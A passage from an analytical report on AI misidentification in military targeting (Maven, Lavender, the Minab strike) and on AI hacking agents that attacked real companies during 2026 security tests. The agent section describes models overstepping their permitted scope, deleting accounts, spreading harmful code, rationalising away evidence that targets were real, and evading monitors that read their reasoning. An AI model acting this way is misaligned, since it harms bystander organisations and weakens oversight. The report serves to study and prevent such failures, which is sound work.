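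Hegseth's advisers later told some Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold the report at least until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the department to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language. The House provision gives the Pentagon a reason to keep describing the inquiry as unfinished.

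### Maven in Somalia

The name Maven refers to both a project and a system, which fail in different ways. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to train software to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite images. Palantir's Maven Smart System then combined these detections with other intelligence in one display. At Minab the known problem was the information in the display, but Maven's image recognition has weaknesses too. US officials told Bloomberg that it adapts poorly to new terrain and that its accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in some conditions. The risk to bystanders is hard to judge from that figure without knowing whether it reflects missed objects, false positives or both.

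*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early use of the Maven recognition software, a case that Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson revealed in her book on the project. In 2019 US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the surveillance covered the compound, but Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

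If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person then wrongly took the men in it for enemies. The detection still put the men in danger, because without it they would probably have driven past unnoticed.

The US military brought Maven to the Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017. Maven's engineers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, which should have limited the distribution shift between training and use. Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian casualties from local and official reports, published Shabibi's study of Maven in Somalia with The Intercept in November 2026. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

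The lack of any sign of a reduction is a fair reply to the claim that AI has already made American strikes safer for civilians. It is harder to show that Maven caused the increase, because its effect would have to be separated from those of several other changes in the same period.

Nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, which gave commanders more freedom to attack with or without help from software. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. The number of strikes also rose steeply. The figures below come from a count by Dave DeCamp of Antiwar.com, reported by Common Dreams.

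| Period | US airstrikes in Somalia | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's eight years | 48 | 6 |
| 2019, the peak of Trump's first term | 63 | 63 |
| Biden's four years | 51 | 13 |
| 2025, before the year had ended | 96 | – |

In 2019 there were more than ten times as many strikes as in an average year under Obama. Even if Maven had halved the number of civilians harmed per strike, the total would have been about five times as high. Comparing harm per strike accounts for the larger number of strikes but not for the looser rules, which could make each strike more dangerous. Strikes also spread from the area around Mogadishu and the south to almost every part of Somalia, so later ones may have hit different kinds of places.

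The casualty data also changed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians from 2007 onwards. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019. If Airwars searched local sources more thoroughly than the Bureau had, or if phones and social media had made deaths easier to report, recorded harm would rise even if the strikes had not changed.

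The military's own figures would not solve this. US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed near El Buur on 1 April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020). The command had first announced that the attack killed five terrorists and no civilians, and it took a year to correct that account (The Intercept, 2019). Both acknowledged deaths came after Maven's arrival, but two are far too few to show a trend.

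A better comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes that did not, from the same months and under the same rules. Only the US military could make this comparison, because it has not disclosed which strikes the software assisted. Evidence from the years under Biden might also help. If harm per strike fell while Maven stayed in use and the rules tightened, the rules would be a more likely explanation than the software.

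### Lavender's claimed error rate

The best-known error rate for military target selection is the 10 per cent that journalists attribute to Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham reported the figure in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets, after interviewing six intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one point had marked about 37,000 people. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 per cent were linked to these groups. The army then approved the system for wide use.

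The Israeli military disputes this description. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, according to Hindustan Times. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since software that cross-references sources can also produce a score. The main dispute is whether officers treated the output as a list of people to attack. Neither the sample nor the list is public, so outsiders cannot check the 10 per cent figure.

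If it is right, Lavender's positive predictive value would be 90 per cent. That is higher than the 16 per cent in the whaling example, but 10 per cent of 37,000 is still 3,700 people wrongly marked. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, so a classifier that wrongly marked only about one in 600 of them would produce that many false positives.

The figure is also imprecise. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 14 per cent. They may also have relied on some of the same intelligence as Lavender, and would then have missed any errors in it. The officers told Abraham that the number of people marked kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. A single error rate cannot apply to every definition, because a broader one would include more police officers, relatives and others with weak links to the group.

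In some of the errors, the system mistook one person for another. If a member of Hamas gave his phone to a brother or son, for example, the system would then follow the wrong person. According to the officers, the human check did little to catch such errors. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, which would not distinguish a Hamas member from his brother or son.

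The 10 per cent also excludes bystanders killed in strikes on correctly identified targets. The officers said that, early in the war, the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior member. If each strike killed even one bystander on average, bystanders would outnumber people killed because of a wrong label by ten to one.

### What outsiders can prove about an algorithm's part

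An American strike in Iraq in 2024 shows how hard it is to link a particular death to a particular AI system. On the night of 2 February, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. In the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, a missile destroyed a car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing beside it. Centcom's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg later that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets that night. The US military eventually acknowledged al-Rawi's death and sent his family a letter of condolence.

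When journalists asked whether AI had played a part, Centcom replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). Jessica Dorsey, who studies military AI at Utrecht University, inferred that the command was not keeping records of how it had chosen targets. It might instead have had records but not wanted to search them. The Independent suggests that al-Rawi is the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted airstrike. That is plausible, but the acknowledgement covers only his death, and nobody has shown that Maven selected the car. Al-Rawi was a bystander, so the analysts may have identified the car correctly.

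Anonymous officials can fill such gaps because they may have seen the target file or interviewed the people who approved it. For Minab, satellite images and reporting by several news organisations support their account of the outdated record. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven is harder to check because it concerns what people were thinking as they worked. Officials might also prefer to blame software, commanders or budget cuts, depending on where they work. Maven's logs and the staff's written instructions would be better evidence of what the software displayed and what its users had reason to expect.

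Wreckage gives investigators a drone's hardware and sometimes its code, which can show what the drone was capable of but not necessarily what it did on its last flight. The evidence is also biased, because a drone that works properly destroys itself, so the best-preserved computers come from those that failed to explode. Investigators were lucky that the module in Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, and Russian engineers can easily encrypt future ones. Small Wars Journal notes that a weapon without a data link leaves no operator's log or video at the base.

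Casualty counts can show that civilians died and, over many attacks, whether harm is rising, but they often cannot show who fired. In November 2025 a monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths around Jamaame in southern Somalia, where US aircraft had just carried out strikes and ground forces were also fighting. The network's data do not show which force caused each death, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* (2026), which relays an Al Jazeera report. An analyst who cannot tell whether a missile or a rifle killed someone cannot determine whether an algorithm proposed the target.

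To establish an algorithm's role in a strike, investigators would need to know what the system received, what it displayed, and what its users did next. For Minab, this could require only a small amount of evidence, including the page reviewers saw for the site, the date of the information on it, and how many minutes passed before someone approved the target.

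## Software agents that attacked the wrong organisations

Investigators of air strikes rarely see a full log of what a system displayed and did, but software agents usually leave one. The agents discussed here are language models connected to computers. The model writes a command, reads the result and writes the next, sometimes for more than a day, and the log records each step and the model's written reasoning. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic has published by far the most detail.

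The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can hack. The designer invents a company, hides secret information (the flag) on one of its machines, and tells the agent to break in and find it. Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, ran all of these tests. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports a similar case in which an OpenAI model, also in an Irregular test, mistook a real website for a fictional target of the same name.

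### How an agent learns what it may attack

An agent's permitted scope is the set of systems it may act on and what it may do to them. Designers can state the scope in the prompt, the written instructions the agent receives at the start. They can also enforce it by blocking network connections to anything else. Anthropic's tests relied on blocking connections. According to the company's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where to look for the flag. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

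Falsely telling the agent that it had no internet access may have done more harm than telling it nothing. An agent that believed this could conclude that every system it reached belonged to the exercise, even when the system was real. It could also dismiss realistic details, because designers add them to exercises on purpose.

| Agent | What it treated the real system as | Signs that the system was real | Known effects |
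|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version (Anthropic) | Part of the exercise | Few that it acknowledged | Changed one system's settings and read a person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | A real company taking part in the exercise | A live website with 433 users | Copied users' data and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Part of a simulated internet | Most of the responses it received | Harmful code ran on 15 outside systems, and the agent entered a security firm's database |
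| Internal research model (Anthropic) | Other competitors' practice targets | Genuine security certificates, later a real company's name | Entered one organisation's system and downloaded files |
| Gemini (Google) | Websites within the test's scope | Not published | Entered three companies' systems |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Not published | Not published | Entered one company's system |

### Agents that took real systems for part of the exercise

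The case of the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to plain misidentification. In January 2026 the agent accidentally made its own target unreachable, according to a reassessment that Anthropic published in September. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. After trying to give up seven more times, it found a machine belonging to an outside party and treated it as part of the exercise. In its written reasoning, 87 per cent of passages described its targets as exercise equipment, and only 1 per cent raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unrelated.

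Google's cases look similar, though less is known about them. *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* (The Business Times) reports that in May, Gemini was looking for information about a fictional company and entered the service of a real company with the same name. Web searches for the name then led it to the systems of two other companies. Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, said that Gemini had taken the websites to be within the scope of the test and had stopped in all three cases. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it retrieved no information.

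Google said it did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That is a generous reading, since the agent had already entered three companies' systems. It is also hard to tell from Google's statements what made Gemini stop, or whether it would stop again.

One good outcome is weak evidence of how an agent usually behaves, as a case involving Anthropic's internal research model shows. The model's practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it on the real internet. It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into one. When it later noticed a real company's name, it declared the system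 out of scope and stopped. In July Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign. Anthropic then reran the model many times from the same point, and it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns.

### Agents that had evidence and went on

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry from which programmers install code. Anthropic thinks the 15 systems that ran it all belonged to security firms checking new packages for malware, which would have limited the damage. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if the internet was real, but it then decided the internet was probably simulated. When the firms' scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted actors.

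To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each response from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1 per cent. It could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so while pursuing the task. This resembles the "scenario fulfillment" that the Navy's experts suggested as an explanation for the Vincennes crew's error, though the causes may differ.

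Anthropic also edited the log to make the internet look more obviously real and reran the model from just before it committed to its plan. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent, the same as before. Adding an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

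When researchers asked the model for the probability that its target was real, it gave a figure of 5 per cent. Under the rule for deciding when to act on a flag, continuing would then be justified only if the harm to a real organisation were less than 19 times the benefit of continuing the exercise. That is hard to defend when the benefit is one more test result. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent. Across many similar exchanges, the model's later answers withdrew or weakened its acknowledgement of possible harm 56 per cent of the time, and it stopped or did less only 7 per cent of the time.

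In July Anthropic said that Claude believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew that claim in September because the claim relied on what the model wrote about itself. Tools for examining the model's internal activity gave weak signs that its stated confidence was exaggerated, but Anthropic considers these signs inconclusive. It is therefore unclear whether the model sincerely misidentified its targets. Its reasoning was at least biased, and better evidence alone would not have reliably stopped the model.

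After more than 1,800 steps against its fictional practice target, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the company in four separate runs. In its reasoning, the model described the website and its users as real, but assumed they were part of the exercise because it could reach them and the name matched. During reruns, it answered yes 89 per cent of the time when asked whether the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time when asked whether it had permission to access the system. But when researchers asked who had granted permission, it always answered that it had none.

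Whether a system is real and whether the agent may attack it are separate questions, and Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7 show the difference.

| Change to the log | Reruns in which the agent acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading |
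| An operator's instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

One could still call this misidentification, since the agent took an unrelated company for a participant in the exercise. But only 1.5 per cent of reruns contained reasoning that questioned who owned the system or who had authorised the attack, so the agent's failure to consider these questions seems at least as important as its mistake about the company.

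### When the designers set the wrong boundary

The test's designers contributed to every one of Anthropic's incidents. They left the internet connection open, gave the agent a false description of its surroundings and never listed the permitted systems. This resembles a badly chosen target profile. If an agent is in effect allowed to attack anything it can reach, it may attack a real company without misreading its instructions.

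Some tasks had also become impossible, which gave the agents a reason to look for other targets. Anthropic reran the internal research model with an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model stopped every time within four steps of discovering that its target was down.

Anthropic first called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but later put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The later view is better supported, because different models behave differently within the same faulty boundary. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next step about 23 per cent of the time, the newer Mythos 5.1 about 85 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the corresponding point in the internal model's log, so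 newer models may be safer on average without being safe in every situation.

Meta said on 5 August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, in The Straits Times, relates that The Information reported the model had altered the victim's internal environment, and that Irregular called the cause the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. The case is hard to classify because these statements do not show whether the agent mistook the service for part of the test or recognised it as real and continued. Meta promised a full retrospective.

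Nobody noticed most of these intrusions at the time. A letter from Rep. Casar's office criticised Anthropic because an April incident, the earliest then known, had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had attacked real organisations, or about one in 23,500. The search missed the January run, so this is not a complete error rate.

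### Names and addresses instead of sensor images

A software agent receives exact names and network addresses, whereas a patrol craft works from blurred radar echoes and pictures. But a name does not show which of two companies the designer meant, and an address does not show who owns the machine or who has agreed to an attack on it. Gemini and Opus 4.7 had to identify which organisation the name referred to, and reading the name more accurately would not have helped them do so.

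Software is also much easier to imitate than a ship. A practice system can send the same responses as a real one, so an agent may be unable to distinguish them by their responses. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulated. That would be a distribution shift with an extreme change in the base rate of simulations, since an assumption that is usually right in training is always wrong once the agent has reached the real internet.

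This also makes safety tests hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But whenever a model justified its actions on the grounds that the environment was simulated, it was correct, so these rates may not predict what the models would do to a real company.

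### A list enforced outside the agent

After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to write down which targets and actions are in scope, and to phrase limits as instructions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of telling an agent that it should not access the internet, instead of claiming that it cannot. Before every evaluation, testers should also check that each task is solvable and that the network is isolated. A monitor that knows the scope should watch the agent and end the exercise if the agent goes out of scope.

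Written limits help, but an agent can stop following them during a long run, which may involve more than a thousand steps. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope into the Mythos 5 log, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the latest thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three more turns since then.

A monitor can fail for the same reason as the agent if it reads the agent's explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. A duty officer who sees the classifier's label before looking at the ship can be misled in the same way. But removing the reasoning does not always help. In the internal model's case, the monitor found the problem only because the model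 had written about the harm.

Judging whether an action looks dangerous does not solve this either, because the exercise requires hacking, and the same commands can be permitted on one machine and forbidden on another. Another of Anthropic's monitors, designed to stop dangerous actions in ordinary programming work, would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 per cent of the internal model's, possibly because the internal model's actions looked like a normal exercise.

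A verified list of permitted systems can help prevent an agent from attacking the wrong organisation. Before the test, a person confirms who owns each system and that the owner has agreed. The network then blocks every other connection, whatever the agent concludes about its surroundings. This is easier than confining a weapon to one area, because a blocked connection never reaches the bystander. Anthropic now requires isolation by default, and Google says its testing partner has changed its processes, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. Irregular says it has fixed all known problems on its side.

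The list can still be wrong if an address passes to a new owner after someone has checked it. The network would then let the agent attack a stranger. Planners at Minab similarly relied on an old record. The block also has to cover every machine in the exercise. The internal model reached the internet through its practice targets, so filtering only that model's machine would not have been enough.

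## Technical safeguards and how they have been tested

A blocked network connection stops a software agent from reaching the wrong organisation, even if the agent has misidentified its target. There is no equally simple barrier between a patrol craft and a freighter a mile away, so the craft's owners have to combine several safeguards, each of which prevents some errors and misses others.

### Leaving doubtful ships alone

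The simplest way to make a machine abstain is a confidence threshold. The craft might act only if its classifier scores a ship above 90 per cent for "whaler", and otherwise leave the ship alone or ask a person ashore. This prevents errors of category if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. The Felixer cat trap provides some field evidence for strict thresholds, since it made wrong choices about 30 times less often on its conservative setting than on its looser one. But in laboratory tests, classifiers were often more confident about unfamiliar types of ship than about familiar ones, and a threshold does not stop mistakes made with high confidence.

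A 90 per cent share also doesn't mean that the label is right nine times in ten. Conformal prediction uses data to set the cut-off so that it carries a guarantee. Suppose the owners run the classifier on 19 ships of known type that weren't in its training data, and note the share it gives to each ship's correct type. They use the second lowest of the 19 shares, say 20 per cent, as the cut-off. For each new ship, the craft then keeps every label with a share of at least 20 per cent.

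| New ship | Cargo | Fishing | Whaler | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2% | 95% | Whaler |
| B | 30% | 5% | 65% | Cargo, whaler |
| C | 88% | 10% | 2% | Cargo |

The craft acts only on ship A, because "whaler" is the only label left for that ship. If the new ship comes from the same pool as the 19 ships, its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The correct label falls below the cut-off only if it takes one of the two lowest places, so the labels kept include it at least 90 per cent of the time.

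That guarantee applies to all ships taken together, and nearly all ships are harmless, so the method could leave "whaler" off every whaler's list and still meet it. It also allows 100 wrong lists for every 1,000 ships. If ten of those lists contained only "whaler", the craft would disable as many harmless ships as it did with no safeguard.

The owners can get a more useful guarantee by comparing each new ship only with harmless ships. If the craft acts only when a ship's whaler score is higher than those of all 999 harmless ships in a reference collection, a new harmless ship has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting it off. To reach the whaling example's standard of 1 in 525,000, they would need 524,999 harmless ships. That is about a third of the number needed to demonstrate the standard in a test, because this guarantee holds only on average over all the collections the owners might have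 gathered, and the chance could be higher with the one they have.

Both versions assume that new ships resemble the reference ships, and a distribution shift breaks that assumption. Suppose 1 per cent of the reference ships have stern ramps, each ship with a ramp has a 10 per cent chance of setting off the craft, and no other harmless ship does. The false positive rate is then 1 in 1,000. In waters where 10 per cent of harmless ships have ramps, the rate is 1 in 100, ten times the guaranteed rate, and the craft's scores would not show the change.

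Abstention also works as a safeguard only when it leaves people safer than acting would, as when a patrol craft lets a ship go. If an air-defence battery abstains, it may let a missile through.

### Sensors that make the same mistake

A camera records a ship's shape, and radar measures its reflections. An underwater microphone can pick up the tones of its engine and propeller, and AIS supplies a name and a declared length. Each can catch errors that the others miss. For instance, a ship that sends a false AIS message still makes the same engine sound, which the microphone can pick up.

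Suppose each of the four checks passes 90 per cent of whalers and wrongly passes 5 per cent of other ships. If their errors are independent, all four will wrongly pass only one harmless ship in 160,000. If 2 of the 1,000 ships are whalers, 99.5 per cent of the ships that pass all four checks would be whalers, but the craft would let about a third of the whalers go.

Now suppose that all four sensors mistake one harmless ship in 1,000 for a whaler. They could make this mistake with the converted whaler in the earlier example, which kept its ramp, hull and engine and may still be listed in a register under its old use. Only about 57 per cent of the ships that all four identify as whalers would then be whalers. A fifth sensor would not help if it made the same mistakes. The sensors measure different physical properties, but the same ship can cause all of them to err. Testers therefore need to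 run all the sensors on the same difficult ships and count how often they fail together.

### Signals from protected objects

A machine can check for a signal that an object sends or displays instead of guessing what the object is. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) and identification friend or foe (IFF) work this way, though a harmless object may send no signal and some signals are false. It is safest to use such a signal only to stop an attack, and not to treat its absence as evidence that the object is a target.

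The red cross has been a protective emblem since the first Geneva Convention of 1864, but it works only if someone sees it. CNA points out that modern battlefield sensors work largely in infrared, where coloured symbols are harder to see. An infrared camera could therefore record a hospital roof clearly without showing the cross on it.

Software that recognises protective emblems could warn an operator who has missed one. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a CNA report by Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), recommends such software and says, without giving figures, that Australian forces have shown its usefulness in field experiments. The report also notes that an emblem doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful, because a place can lose its protection and an enemy can misuse the symbol. An alert should therefore prompt the operator to look more closely.

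In 2026, critics said that American tests of targeting software leave out humanitarian emblems, a criticism that goes back to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. According to the article, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. This can be checked against Pentagon policy. The article also says that emblems "appear to be absent" from training sets or that models treat them as background, but this claim is weaker because the article doesn't examine any training set. Testers might also check for emblems without being required to.

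Just Security proposes pass/fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. Passing 100 tests in a row would show only that a system probably misses fewer than 3 emblems in 100 under those conditions, and showing a lower miss rate would take more tests. The tests would also have to include dirty, folded and partly hidden emblems, and the many logos of aid organisations that have no emblem of their own under the Geneva Conventions. Aid convoys are also hard to distinguish from military ones because they often use armoured vehicles and a lot of radio equipment, as armies do.

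Other proposals would make the emblem itself easier for machines to detect. *A next generation protective emblem* considers one that sensors could read at several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. Such an emblem would fail if it lost power or if its cryptographic keys did not reach a field hospital in time. According to Just Security, technical hurdles would slow its adoption.

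The Red Cross has been working since 2020 on a digital emblem for the computers of hospitals and aid organisations. In ADEM, a design by researchers at ETH Zurich, a protected computer sends out a cryptographically signed statement of its status, and authorities such as states can add signatures to vouch for it. Attackers can check for the emblem without revealing that they intend to attack, so armed forces have less reason to avoid checking. The emblem only helps if the attacker checks it and chooses to obey. It would not have protected most of the companies that software agents broke into in 2026, because ordinary businesses have no right to display it.

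### Limits on place, time and type of target

Some safeguards work even if the machine can't tell one ship from another. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. A moored mine has to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. In a one-knot current, a mine drifts less than two kilometres in an hour, so the time limit also restricts the area where a drifting mine is dangerous.

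The mechanism that should make a mine harmless can fail, or the people who lay the mine can ignore the rule requiring it. In September 2022 a drifting mine that was still live damaged a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea. A 1996 protocol on landmines limits such failures for anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance. At most one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and with a backup, such as a battery that runs down, at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If one in ten does fail to destroy itself, the backup has to disable 99 per cent of those mines, including any with damage that affects both mechanisms.

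An automatic shutdown on a patrol craft could disconnect the launcher after a set number of hours, or when the craft leaves its patrol area or loses contact with shore. The owners would have to decide what happens next, because a craft that shuts down in a shipping lane becomes a hazard.

Confining a machine to a bounded area keeps it away from bystanders elsewhere and can raise the proportion of real targets among the objects it encounters. The machine checks its position from satellite navigation against a boundary on a map, so jamming or a false satellite signal can defeat the check. The boundary does not protect bystanders already inside it, such as the freighter Jagvivek on the Hawaiian test range. It also limits only where the machine may look for targets, so the explosive may still land outside.

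In a Swedish demonstration in January 2026, a drone found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits and kept a pilot in reserve, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The article shows that a small drone can choose a target inside a boundary, but it gives little idea of how often the drone would choose a wrong one, because it describes a single strike and reports no error rate.

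Limiting the types of target a system may attack reduces errors most when the limits exclude objects that are military only because of their current use, such as requisitioned trucks.

No-strike lists name what a machine must not attack. Software can compare every proposed target with the list and stop the attack if it finds a match. This protects listed sites even when the classifier misidentifies them, but not a hospital that opened last week or an aid convoy that has moved since the last update. It is also difficult to decide how wide the protected zone around a site should be. The school in Minab stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A 100-yard zone around the school would have covered part of the installation, so planners would have had a reason to narrow the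 zone or override it.

### Expiry dates and the checks added to Maven

An expiry date addresses outdated records, the error behind the Minab strike. Each record shows when somebody last verified it, and the system flags it for a new check after a set period. If 1 per cent of fixed sites changed their use each year, nearly 10 per cent of the records would be wrong after ten years without checks. Annual checks would keep the share at or below about 1 per cent.

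American planners apparently had a similar safeguard in the Pentagon's target-development platform, which issued alerts calling for re-verification. Commanders bypassed these alerts, according to CNN reporting summarised in Aydogan (2026), *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Analysts had updated information on mobile and higher-threat sites first. This was sensible because missile launchers move more often than buildings change use, but it left much of the information on fixed sites more than ten years old.

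When target information is out of date, officers are supposed to check it against newer data from the agency that supplies satellite imagery, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that without comparing new photographs with old ones, reviewers had little reason to doubt the record, but if CNN is right, the alerts gave them a reason to doubt it.

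A warning is a weak safeguard if a busy commander can dismiss it. A stronger safeguard would remove an expired record from the target list until a named person had compared it with a recent image. This check would have delayed some strikes on real military sites, and commanders in a hurry would want exceptions. If the system recorded each exception, investigators could at least see who made it and why.

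After the strike, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir reportedly made dozens of changes to Maven. Besides checking for inconsistent intelligence, the software can now help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The military also added more public information to its targeting process.

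Maven still can't correct the master database, so an analyst could reject a false record in Maven but leave it in the database for the next planner, much as the 2019 note on the Minab site stayed in a separate system. There is little evidence that the new checks work, since the report that they have caught some anomalies doesn't show how many they missed. The Pentagon could measure this by planting outdated records of sites that are now schools or clinics and counting how many the software flags.

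### Tests that count wrong targets

A test that contains only tanks can't show how often a system would attack buses. Overall accuracy doesn't show this either, even when the test includes both kinds of vehicle. Suppose two systems each examine 100 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, and each labels 120 of the 200 correctly, an accuracy of 60 per cent. The first recognises every bus but only 20 armoured vehicles. The second recognises every armoured vehicle but only 20 buses, and would attack the other 80.

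Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. The danger to civilians is hard to judge from this overall figure without separate rates for each class of object.

Tests should include the harmless people and objects that most resemble the targets. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) gives the example of software that learns to treat groups of armed men as targets, although in some places people carry rifles to hunt or to celebrate. Tests of such software should include people carrying rifles for these reasons. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of a class, testers need about 300 examples of that class without an error, or about 6,000 for 20 classes.

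In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology group, published the results of a test of drones that guide themselves to moving vehicles. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* says each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. Seven companies took part, with up to three attempts each. Six made the two hits needed to pass, and the ministry recommended their drones for purchase.

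The published criteria count only hits, with no mention of civilian vehicles, decoys or a penalty for hitting the wrong target. This is partly because the ministry was testing guidance and says that a person decides whether to attack. But a guidance system can also switch from the chosen vehicle to another one nearby, and a test with a single vehicle can't reveal that.

The standard is loose even as a measure of hits, because a drone that hits half the time has a 50 per cent chance of scoring at least two hits in three attempts. The organisers could have added a civilian van to every run at little cost. Seven companies with three attempts each would have made at most 21 runs. Even if no drone had hit the van, the rate of wrong hits across the group could still have been as high as 13 per cent, so buyers would need many more runs before relying on the result.

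Tests also go out of date. An update that halves a classifier's average error rate may still double its rate for ferries, because retraining changes how the network responds to every kind of ship. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires new tests after changes to a system. Testers should retest every class each time and add images that the developers haven't seen, or the developers may learn to pass the old test. A system also needs another test when it moves to a new region, even if its software stays the same. A proposal in Just Security would require commanders to certify, before deployment, that a system has been checked against local civilian conditions and aid organisations.

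### Using AI to prevent misidentification

AI can also catch mistakes that people make. Lewis and Ilachinski argue this from CNA's analysis of several thousand incidents of civilian harm. Besides recognising emblems, they suggest software that warns a crew focused on a target when somebody walks into the target area. Other software could compare a new image with the one used for an earlier estimate of civilian harm and detect changes, such as an extra car beside a house. Software could also detect when a crew tracking one vehicle has switched to following a civilian vehicle by mistake.

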